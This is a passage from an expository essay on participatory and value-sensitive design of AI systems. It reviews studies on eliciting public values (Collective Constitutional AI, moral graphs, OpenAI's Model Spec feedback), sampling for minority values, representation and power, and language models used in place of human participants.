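The team added the resulting tool to the software the charity's staff used. It shows 12 recommended recipients and how each group ranked them, and a person makes the final choice.

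### When the system acts for someone

These five projects all concern systems that score, rank or match people or their work. Two studies from 2026 look at AI in situations where who performs an action matters most.

In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked eight Korean Christians to keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks. They identified four values from the diaries and interviews: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then designed four imaginary AI systems around these values and showed them to 21 Korean Christians. Authenticity, meaning a genuine connection to the divine, was crucial. Participants often felt that the mere presence of an AI weakened it, especially if the AI guided the prayer too much.

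Adding a feature, a design team's usual response to a missing value, may not work here because even a well-written prayer from software may not feel like the person's own. Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice. They did not intend to build a product, and participants reacted to storyboards, so the study cannot show how people would feel after praying with such a system for a month.

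In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied people who had already delegated tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. OpenClaw runs on a user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps, and can edit files and use the person's accounts before the person sees any result. Ma and colleagues used a language model to code 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own experience with it. For each post, the model recorded a value, the part of the system the value concerned, and whether the person's experience had met that value.

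They started with all the values on Friedman's list of 13 except courtesy. After reading a sample of posts, they added nine others, including affordability, dependability and meaningful human control. Values came up unusually often, compared with the mix of topics in all the posts, in connection with the limits users set: what the agent could spend and open, what it recorded, and when it had to ask permission. This was not true of the underlying language model. Values were met least often in posts about how the agent accounted for the resources it used, at 35 percent.

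Designers of an agent that acts for someone therefore need to ask what the agent may do, as well as what outcomes the person wants. Suppose the emergency housing tool accepted places on families' behalf. A parent who trusted its ranking might still want to approve each place before the tool accepted it, or to forbid the tool from opening a school record while comparing journeys. She might also want to know how long she had to reverse a decision. A tool that only ranks places raises fewer of these questions, because the parent sees the list before any action is taken.

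Some of the study's figures follow partly from how the researchers defined their categories. For example, values were met in 68 percent of posts about how well the agent did a task but in only 11 percent of posts about exposure to risk, partly because people rarely write about exposure to risk when things go well. The researchers could see the model's labels when they checked the coding of 400 posts, which may have increased agreement. Nobody in the study took part in designing anything. The posts come from OpenClaw's users, so they probably contain little about indirect stakeholders, such as a colleague who receives an email the agent wrote.

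### Did participation make the systems better?

Each of these studies found values or conflicts that a designer could easily have missed. Two of the projects also made a comparison, which is needed to show that a system improved because people took part.

Zhu and colleagues compared newcomers whom the software had judged suitable for a project but treated in different ways. They measured each person's edits to the project's articles in the following week as a share of their edits the week before. The figures below come from their statistical model.

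| What happened to the newcomer | Experienced newcomers | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| An organizer saw the recommendation and invited them | 81% | 19% |
| An organizer saw the recommendation but did not invite them | 33% | 9% |
| A researcher sent a standard invitation | 33% | 12% |
| A researcher sent a thank-you message | 4% | 34% |
| Nobody contacted them | 38% | 18% |

Activity fell in every group, but it fell much less among experienced newcomers whom organizers had invited. The difference between 81 and 38 percent was statistically significant, but no other difference from the uncontacted newcomers was significant. The thank-you messages also produced odd, non-significant results, which suggest that the data are noisy.

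The organizers' personal invitations seemed to work, but the organizers also chose whom to invite. They could look through a newcomer's history first and may have picked people who would have stayed anyway. The researchers sent their standard messages to newcomers chosen at random, and those messages had no detectable effect. The difference between the two results is therefore weak evidence for letting the organizers send invitations themselves, as they wished.

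One way to reduce the problem is to include everyone on the organizers' lists, invited or not. Organizers invited 34 percent of the experienced newcomers on their lists, so the average for the whole group is roughly 0.34 × 81 + 0.66 × 33, or 49 percent. That is 11 points above the newcomers whom nobody contacted, compared with 43 points for the invited newcomers alone. Even the 11-point gap may reflect how the software chose people for the lists.

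Zhu and colleagues offer other possible explanations, such as the organizers' reputation or the help they gave after the invitation. Their experiment also tested invitations rather than participation in design. All the recommendations came from software shaped by the same survey, so the experiment can't show how a tool built without the survey would have done. The team had made room for beginners because Wikipedia needs them, but organizers' invitations had no measurable effect on them. One beginner replied that they could not find the project's page.

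Lee and colleagues tested their algorithm on the charity's past donations and report that it distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without making delivery less efficient. This is evidence that the charity could improve on its existing practice. But the staff had often chosen for convenience, so an algorithm that an engineer designed without asking anyone, giving some weight to poverty and travel time, might also have been more equitable. To isolate the effect of participation, the team would have needed to test such an algorithm on the same donations.

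Participants also said they trusted the food algorithm and considered it fair. Eight of the original 23 had dropped out after the early sessions because their schedules or jobs changed, and those who stayed had spent hours building models of themselves. Their approval matters to a charity that depends on volunteers, but approval from volunteers who had no part in the design would be stronger evidence.

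## Identifying values for general-purpose models

The designers of the food donation algorithm knew whom to ask because they knew what decision it would make. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because its developers don't know what decisions it will influence or whom to ask about them. In a single hour, the same model may advise a parent on whether to accept a hotel room across the city, draft an eviction notice for a landlord and help the parent's child with an essay. Each task is a separate decision context with its own stakeholders. Nobody can list every context in advance, and the model may affect almost anyone.

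### Why scale makes participation difficult

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that people cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for everything. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The researchers reviewed attempts to involve outsiders in building such models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), public votes on rules, and red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. They classified each attempt using Delgado and colleagues' four modes of participation. Most attempts only consulted people or included them in discussions, a limit the researchers call the "participatory ceiling", though a few exploratory projects went further.

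The researchers attribute this ceiling on participation partly to corporate control. Few organizations can afford to build these models, and the companies among them answer mainly to their shareholders. These companies have generally avoided liability for what others do with their products, and working with advocacy groups exposes them to criticism. But the researchers think the ceiling would remain even if a university or a government built the model, because participation depends on what people know about their own surroundings. A teacher can foresee what a tutoring program would do to a class, but has much less to go on when asked whether "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions" matters more for a language model.

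Their solution is to add a layer between the foundation model and its applications, called the subfloor, where organizations in one domain, such as health care, would share data, tests and rules. In one of their examples, patient groups pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve a tool that transcribes medical appointments. Each clinic then decides with its own patients whether to use the tool. For emergency housing, charities and parents' groups could collect test cases from many cities, including families who have left violent partners. A council could start from those cases and add its own 30-minute limit on the journey to school.

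The three case studies are hypothetical, though the researchers discussed each with an expert in the field. They acknowledge that a large subfloor could become another central authority, and that it is unclear who would be responsible when a model causes harm. The rules would also need a secure place in the system. They could go in the system prompt, but Neumann and colleagues show how quickly such instructions can change. In July 2025, xAI removed a line allowing its chatbot Grok to make politically incorrect claims, then added a similar one three days later.

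Many people use chatbots directly, which leaves a bigger gap. A parent who asks one about the hotel room on her phone is not using the council's system, so she gets the developer's defaults instead of the housing charities' rules. Even if Suresh and colleagues are right about the ceiling, somebody still has to identify the values behind those defaults.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to propose and vote on such values. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers using written principles, known as a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the procedure:

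1. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.
3. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive, unclear and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
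4. They kept the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's.

To measure support, they first used software to divide participants into two opinion groups, A and B, by how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of group A that agreed multiplied by the share of group B that agreed:

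score = P(agree in A) × P(agree in B)

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723. Suppose 95 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B agree with a statement, and group A has 65 percent of the participants. About 83 percent of everyone agrees, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so the statement fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which understates how much the score protects the smaller group. But the formula protects only minorities that the software has identified as a group. If a minority that might well include parents who had left violent partners makes up 10 percent of each group, and only they object, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the statement passes, however strongly they object.

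The public constitution shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, and it included a principle that answers should be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not specifically cover. None of the 21 starting statements mentioned disability, so participants identified this value themselves.

The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the other model for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which means it would win about 53 percent of comparisons.

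Because the models differed only in their constitutions, something in the public constitution probably reduced the bias. The cause may have been something other than the public's values, since the public constitution also mostly encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's concentrated on discouraging bad behaviour, and the researchers had removed repetition from the public one. They had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle.

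The researchers also removed some proposals that didn't apply to chatbots at the time. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. An agent such as OpenClaw, which can use a person's accounts, could now send such a report. Designers therefore have to decide whether it should, and the vote didn't address that question.

### Group discussions and interviews by chatbot

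People can vote on a statement without explaining what they mean by it. In *STELA* (2024), Bergman and colleagues sought fuller explanations through discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Participants reacted to concrete examples of a language model's writing, much as patients reacted to mock-ups of heart implant bracelets. The discussions produced norms for a model's behaviour and the reasons behind them, but no retrained model. Suresh and colleagues observe that many projects of this kind leave it unclear how anyone should use the results.

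In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about three deliberately divisive questions a user might ask, including a request for advice about abortion. The chatbot asked what a good answer should pay attention to, then turned the reply into a "values card". A card for the parent in the housing example might be called "An adult the child trusts" and have the model consider who the boy talks to when he is upset and whether he could still see that person after a move.

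Participants then compared pairs of cards for the same situation and judged whether someone who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. When enough people agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the cards, and the arrows formed a "moral graph". The values with the most arrows pointing to them were the ones a model should use in that situation.

This method comes closer to identifying values than a vote on prepared statements does, because each card starts from something a participant said and applies to a particular kind of situation. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if others did not judge their value the wisest. These figures measure approval of the process. The study did not train a model, so it could not test whether people would approve of the resulting answers. The chatbot also wrote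 the cards, so a participant might have accepted a well-written card that slightly changed what they meant.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec. The company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reports pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger attempt to turn such feedback into changes to the document.

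About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, rather than reading the Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria for a good answer, and wrote criteria of their own. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions. The fourth came from GPT-4o.

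A second model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80 percent figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50 percent. Four answers make six pairs, so a person and the model could agree on five of them (83 percent) and still disagree about which answer is best. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

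OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher cannot read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

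Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They did not show participants the final proposals to check that they had understood their views. Staff had reason to consider more than the rankings, since a participant judging one political message has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a million of them. The process still counts as consultation on Delgado and colleagues' scale, because the company decided what to do with every answer.

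### Do agreed principles settle concrete cases?

All four exercises let participants introduce values, but that was rarely the main activity in the two largest ones:

| Exercise | What participants mainly did | How they could add a value | Who decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Voted on statements | Write a statement after 30 votes | Researchers, using the votes and a cut-off they chose |
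| STELA | Discussed a model's answers | Raise it in the discussion | Researchers, who interpreted the discussions |
| Moral graph | Spoke to a chatbot and compared values | Describe it in the interview | Participants' judgements, on cards the chatbot wrote |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Ranked four answers | Explain a ranking or write a criterion | OpenAI's internal review |

In Collective Constitutional AI, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The votes help with value aggregation because they show which statements have wide support, but they cannot reveal a value that nobody has written down. OpenAI's rankings have a similar limit, because a ranking can show which answer a participant preferred without showing why. The written explanations are more informative, but someone has to interpret them.

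Huang and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign of common ground that could guide how developers train models. Some of that agreement is real, since the median statement scored 0.70 across the two opinion groups before the researchers selected any. But the final constitution overstates how much the public agrees, because the selection rule removed the most divisive statements. These included statements on whether an AI should put individual liberty or the common good first, which is the kind of value conflict a designer needs to know about.

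Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to help write a letter objecting to homeless families moving into the street. The public constitution includes principles that the AI should assist users with their questions, treat everyone equally well and help communities flourish together. Most people would probably accept all three but could still disagree about whether the chatbot should write the letter, refuse, or write it and mention the families' situation. Each response fits at least one of the principles.

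The trained model shows a similar problem. Participants wanted an AI that gives balanced information reflecting all sides and also sticks with facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was real, whereas the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. On political questions, the public model declined to give an opinion more often. Explaining the facts and declining to give an opinion can both count as objective, and most people would probably accept the answer about the moon. But the model had to determine which questions have a factual answer and which are matters of opinion, and many political arguments are about that distinction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it.

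OpenAI's Spec, for example, said that a model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which the company admits could lead to different rankings of the same answers. More detailed principles help to some extent. A study that *C3AI* cites found that a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model relatively harmless, but that specific ones gave finer control.

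Broad principles therefore rule out answers that hardly anyone would defend, and the fall in measured bias suggests that they can change behaviour well beyond the statements people voted on. They are much less useful for choosing between answers that reasonable people would defend. Asking people about specific cases avoids part of this problem, but a developer then has to generalize from the cases to a rule, which OpenAI concedes is "not an exact science". OpenAI's participants also judged each case on its own, without weighing one principle against another.

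### What reached the companies' documents

Anthropic adopted at least one value from its public exercise, Collective Constitutional AI. The Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, reports that the company had added a principle from the exercise on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution. One principle is a small share of the 95 ideas, but about half of them were already in the constitution.

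In January 2026, Anthropic replaced that list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the character and judgement it wants Claude to have. The announcement mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Consulting experts is different from asking the public which values matter, though experts in law or psychology may well notice problems that a survey would miss. It is unclear how much the 2023 exercise influenced the new text.

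OpenAI's 2025 exercise was tied more directly to the Model Spec, since the company committed to adopting some of the proposed changes in the next release. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is investing in public feedback mechanisms, such as collective alignment, to help keep people in control of how AI behaves.

On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct a model. The 2025 participants compared answers to particular prompts and did not draw up a list of basic values, so their rankings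 could have supported these five only indirectly, if at all.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz notes that few people would object to any of the five values, but that the values often conflict. He also criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

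The revision also dropped sections instructing the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz replied that loving humanity is not a matter of style. They disagree about what belongs on a list of values. Loving humanity probably counts as a value under value sensitive design's definition, and OpenAI could have asked its survey participants whether they agreed.

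### Identifying values during use

Every exercise so far asked people about a model's behaviour before they used it or separately from their own use. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) proposes co-construction, in which users also identify values while they work with a model and help decide how it responds.

The study involved 12 people from different academic disciplines who used language models as research assistants. Two weeks before the workshops, participants received a "misalignment diary" for recording moments when an answer did not fit the situation. They noted what they had wanted, where the answer had gone wrong and what they did about it. In four workshops of about three hours each, participants discussed which values had been at risk. They then used pictures and samples of interface elements, such as buttons and sliders, to imagine how they might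 want to intervene.

Participants rarely described these moments as ethical violations. More often, they said the model had surprised them, failed at the task or behaved in a way that felt socially wrong. They identified values such as research integrity and sustainability from these incidents. Some wanted maps or sliders to understand and adjust the model's behaviour. Others saw choosing not to use the model as a way to protect what mattered to them, as several people had in the study of AI and prayer.

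Because a diary entry starts from a real event, it can reveal values that a survey about AI in general would miss. Focusing on one kind of work at a time also restores a decision context. But the researchers recruited participants through their own academic networks. Nobody built or tested the controls that participants imagined, so the study shows how people might want to take part but not whether a model would respond well if they did.

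Users can also record only what they notice in their own conversations. If a chatbot drafts an eviction notice, the landlord who requested it may be satisfied, but the tenant who receives it was not part of the conversation and cannot record an objection there.

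## Who is missed or misrepresented

Tenants who receive eviction notices written by a chatbot go unheard because nobody consults them. Studies that do consult the people affected can still miss some of them, especially when the sample is small, and many studies of values have only 10 to 20 participants.

### The chance of missing a value

Suppose that a share p of the people a system affects hold some value, and that researchers pick n of those people at random. Each person picked has a probability of 1 − p of not holding the value, so the chance that nobody in the sample holds it is

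(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of parents hold a value and the housing team interviews 12 parents chosen at random, there is a 54 percent chance (0.95¹²) that none of them holds it.

| Share who hold the value | Chance that 12 random interviews miss it | Interviews needed to get the chance below 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 14 |
| 10% | 28% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 89% | 299 |

If ten different values each matter to 5 percent of parents, 12 interviews will miss 5.4 of them on average.

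Medical researchers sometimes plan interviews this way. *Qualitative assessment of the patient experience of primary hyperoxaluria type 1*, a study of a rare disease, set a target of 28 patients to give a 90 percent chance of hearing any theme that 5 to 10 percent of patients share. By the formula, the chance is 76 percent for a theme shared by 5 percent of patients and 95 percent for one shared by 10 percent.

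The formula underestimates the chance of missing a value because it assumes that everyone who holds the value mentions it. If only half do, 12 interviews miss a value held by 5 percent of people 74 percent of the time, and the team needs 119 interviews instead of 59 for a 95 percent chance of hearing it. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* compared 28 sets of interviews with this kind of calculation, and none fitted. People tended to repeat the same prominent ideas and leave out less obvious ones. The paper concludes that a small sample with many follow-up questions finds more than a large sample with few or none. Asking more follow-up questions is probably the best remedy for a team with little money.

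Researchers often stop interviewing when they no longer hear anything new, a point they call saturation. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* turns this into a rule. In its example, the first four interviews produce 37 themes and the next two add seven, or 19 percent, so the interviews continue until the figure falls to 5 percent or less. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to calculating saturation for thematic analysis, a common way of finding themes in interviews. The rule also counts only themes raised by the people interviewed, so a run of interviews with no new themes might mean that the list is complete or that everyone came from the same drop-in centre.

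Recruiting through one organization can undo the benefit of a larger sample. Parents who have left violent partners may avoid an agency where the partner could look for them. If 5 percent of the city's parents hold a value but only 1 percent of the agency's clients do, a team that arranges 59 interviews through the agency has a 55 percent chance of missing it. If none of the agency's clients hold it, the team won't find it there however many people it interviews. The team would do better to recruit a few people each through a school, a refuge and a night shelter.

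In purposive sampling, researchers choose people who are likely to add something new. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, simulated interviews in hypothetical populations and found that it took significantly fewer interviews to find all the themes when every new interview added at least one theme than when people were chosen at random. Real researchers can't know in advance who will add a theme, so they should expect a smaller gain.

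Suppose that one parent in ten has left a violent partner, and that half of these parents, but no others, hold a certain value. A team that interviews 12 parents at random has a 54 percent chance of missing it. If the team reserves three of the 12 interviews for parents who have left violent partners, the chance falls to 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. To do this, the team has to know that the group exists. It also no longer learns how common the value is, since it might hear the value from two parents in 12 only because it sought them out.

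### Speaking from a group and speaking for it

A parent in a random sample helps the sample resemble the population, but has no authority to agree to anything for other parents. Elected representatives have that authority, even if they are quite unlike the people who voted. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) quotes the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who describes representation as acting in people's interest "in a manner responsive to them", but the people in a random sample do not have to respond to anyone.

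Delgado and colleagues found both ideas in the traditions they compared. Deliberation theory picks a random group to reflect the population's range of views, while some forms of participatory democracy rely on representatives who act, at least nominally, for a community. They support different claims:

| Who takes part | What their answers can support | What their answers cannot support |
|---|---|---|
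| A random sample of parents | An estimate of how many parents hold a value | A promise on behalf of other parents |
| Parents chosen for their different circumstances | A fuller list of values | An estimate of how common each value is |
| Someone whom parents elected | An agreement, for which parents can hold that person to account | A claim that most parents share that person's values |
| An advocate whom the council picked | A warning about harms the advocate has seen | A claim that parents agreed |

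If a council appoints two parents to a board and they approve an AI tool, the council may report that parents support it. But nobody elected the two parents, and two people cannot reflect the views of hundreds of families. It is safer to build the list of values from varied interviews, use a random survey to estimate how much weight parents give each value, and negotiate the tool's requirements with people whom parents have chosen.

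The UTOPIA project worked with a union that could legitimately speak for graphical workers, but critics of the project complained that the women who typed the journalists' copy lost out. A representative answers to the people who granted the authority, so a team should ask whom the representative leaves out.

### How designers' priorities differ from the public's

Designers who cannot reach the people affected often rely on their own sense of what matters. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared AI practitioners' priorities with the public's. The researchers surveyed 743 people recruited to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. Participants chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems in general. They also rated values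 for particular systems, such as one that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, and said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

Among the public, 76 percent put safety in their top five values, and more than 60 percent chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most values as less important in specific systems. The two groups agreed on how to resolve some conflicts between values, such as putting privacy before performance, but the public split almost evenly between fairness and performance.

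Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning explains about 27 percent of the difference between practitioners and the public on fairness. Liberal respondents were more likely to favour fairness, and 52 percent of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26 percent of the public. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important, and the practitioner group included fewer of both, which explains about 15 percent of the practitioners' lower ratings.

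The practitioners answered a call on Twitter or one company's mailing lists, so they may not be typical. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, who made up 31 percent of the public sample and 20 percent of the practitioners, so the remaining public sample may match the census less well. A bigger limitation for identifying values is that the 12 values came mostly from published AI ethics guidelines. The survey shows that the two groups weigh these values differently, but not whether they would have listed different ones.

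More recent surveys also find gaps, though they measure attitudes to AI rather than rankings of values. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 AI experts saw less risk and more benefit in 71 possible developments than 1,100 members of the public did. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Among the practitioners, 31 percent would let companies train AI on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4 percent of the public. Participants came from mailing lists and social media, so the exact figures may not hold more widely, but the gap is large. The review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) also concludes that practitioners' priorities often differ from users'.

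Jakesch and colleagues suggest using guidelines to ask practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference. A team can inexpensively check its ranking of values against that of crowdworkers, whose priorities in the study largely matched the public's. Jakesch and colleagues did not test whether practitioners who saw such a comparison would design anything differently.

Adding one person from each missing group to the design team would help less than it seems. Respondents who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance. The type of system, the sample and people's backgrounds together explained only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in how important people considered each value. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but much of it is probably disagreement within groups. If a third of a group disagrees with the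 majority, three members picked at random will all hold the majority view about 30 percent of the time. A team should therefore interview several people from each group and record where they disagree, instead of recording a single position for a group such as parents.

### Why people stay away or hold back

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) observe in *Power to the People?* that participation always excludes someone, typically the very worst off. They mention people with low literacy, people with no time to look for opportunities, and people outside the right networks. A parent who works nights and lives in a hotel room with two children is unlikely to attend a three-hour workshop even if invited, so the parents who do attend may be those with the least urgent needs.

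Shorter interviews, childcare and visits to the hotel should all help. The dropouts from the food donation project show how much time matters, but they are only indirect evidence that these remedies would work. The team can at least compare the parents who came with everyone it invited, and then look for the kinds of parents who are missing.

Participation also takes effort that may mainly benefit someone else. Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" but ends with "they profit". Their modern example is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled images. Its makers used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries, and Birhane and colleagues note that published work often fails to discuss such contributors.

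Paying participants solves part of this problem, but giving them control over the results solves more of it. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition software. They refused to give the recordings to companies and set rules requiring any technology built from the recordings to benefit Māori people directly. This is a single case with no comparison, but it shows how much people may contribute when they trust that they will benefit.

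Language barriers also exclude people, and translating their answers afterwards can introduce errors, as it did with the Dutch consultations. In the Masakhane community, which works on machine translation for African languages, speakers of the languages collected, translated and evaluated the data themselves. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined, with no entry requirements, and they produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could still use this work without helping the people who did it. The housing team should have someone who speaks the parents' language conduct the interviews and name the values before anyone translates them.

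Differences in status can keep people quiet even when they take part. A parent may not criticize a caseworker who is present and will choose her next placement. The obvious remedy is to meet parents separately, as the researchers on child protection did in two of their seven workshops. They did not set out to measure the effect, so the case for separate meetings rests mostly on common sense.

A harder problem arises when people have adjusted their hopes to their circumstances, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. A parent who has moved four times in two years may say that she no longer minds moving. Arnstein's housewives might have asked for more than playgrounds if they had known their other options, but better information might not change this parent's answer, because she may mean what she says.

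The capability approach would let designers give stability weight anyway. But if designers may discount any answer they consider adapted, they can overrule parents whenever they like. It seems better to show the parent realistic alternatives, ask her again later, and talk to families with similar experiences who have since had a settled home. One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed had seen many participants change their priorities during a project. This supports asking more than once, though it doesn't show that later answers are less adapted than first ones.

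### People nobody can ask

A baby in emergency housing has a great deal at stake and cannot answer questions. An advocate can speak for the baby, but advocates bring their own views. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) describes a history of this problem in disability. Caretakers and relatives of people with autism may press for medical treatment, while many people with autism would prefer accommodations and less stigma. Research has also used blindfolded sighted people to stand in for blind people, who experience the world quite differently.

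Advocates are most useful when someone can correct them. School-age children can draw or tell stories about where they have lived. Teenagers and young adults who spent part of their early childhood in emergency housing can point out what an advocate for today's young children has overlooked. Their memories will be incomplete, and housing may have changed since, but they can complain without risking a placement. The workshops on child protection included only one such person, so researchers could try involving more.

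People who do not exist yet cannot correct an advocate who misrepresents them. Families who will lose their homes in ten years cannot elect a representative now, and no survey can include them. The council can set a date for rebuilding the list of values, when some of those families will be able to answer. It can also avoid commitments that would be expensive to reverse, such as a 15-year contract for a tool with fixed criteria. For people in the distant future, designers can only assume what anyone is likely to need, and they should label these assumptions as such.

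### Power and the limits of participation

Better recruitment would not resolve all of Birhane and colleagues' concerns. They support participatory AI but argue that people expect too much of it. A company's workshop cannot replace legislation, because citizens in a democracy have a right to hold decision-makers to account, whereas workshop participants have only the influence the organizer allows. Participation can also strengthen an unjust authority. In the 1920s, for example, British colonial administrators in Africa made colonial rule look like self-government by governing through local chiefs.

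They also examine the Data Card Playbook, a set of exercises that helps people document datasets. Participants have fixed roles and tasks, so they can improve the documentation but have little chance to question what the dataset is for. This kind of participation would do nothing to stop a better dataset from making a system for tracking refugees more accurate.

Their argument about measurement is less convincing. They say the benefits of participation, such as empowerment and shared knowledge, are gradual and intangible, so a cost-benefit analysis can make participation look wasteful. That may well be true of empowerment. But a team can count how many values participants added to a list and how many of those led to a requirement, and it should not blame its method of measurement if both counts are zero.

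In 2019, VSD researchers Friedman and Hendry called accounting for power one of VSD's "grand challenges" and wrote that the approach had not yet explicitly addressed differences in power among stakeholders. A VSD team can record that parents value stability and the council values low cost, but the method includes no guidance on handling the council's control of the budget.

Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, add that designers may lack power too. Some iPhone apps had used the addresses of connected devices to locate people without their permission. In 2017, Apple blocked all apps from accessing these addresses, which also broke legitimate network apps. A developer who wanted to protect privacy and keep such an app running had no say. No single company can impose changes like this on Bitcoin, where a change needs support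 from developers, the people who run the network, currency exchanges and owners. But most larger systems of this kind have a core group of developers with extra rights.

Jacobs and colleagues identify four factors that determine how power affects a VSD project:

- how many parties share control of the wider system
- whether the designers work on its core or on something that depends on it
- when other parties can use their power
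- whether they can use it during the conceptual, empirical or technical work

The housing tool might run on a supplier's software that accepts only three ranking criteria. Parents could then speak freely in interviews and see stability added to the list, but the supplier could still block it during the technical work. The team should find out who can block a change before it asks parents what they want, and the council could write the right to add criteria into its contract. Jacobs and colleagues reason from cases and have not tested a remedy, but this one takes little effort and the failure it prevents is easy to foresee.

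### Language models as participants

Delgado and colleagues found that teams short of time or money often rely on human and algorithmic proxies. A language model, for example, can play a homeless parent in seconds. Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 papers and commercial products that explore using models in place of human participants. Fourteen mention speed or scale, eight mention cost, eight mention more diverse data, and six mention protecting people from harm. The last reason is a serious one, because an interview about a violent partner can distress a parent, and a simulation would spare them that.

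Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome practical problems, such as invented facts and a poor grasp of minority opinions. Their main objection would remain, because a team that replaces participants with a model takes away their power to withdraw, complain or report the project to the authorities. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls simulated representation without voice or accountability "a form of technocratic ventriloquism".

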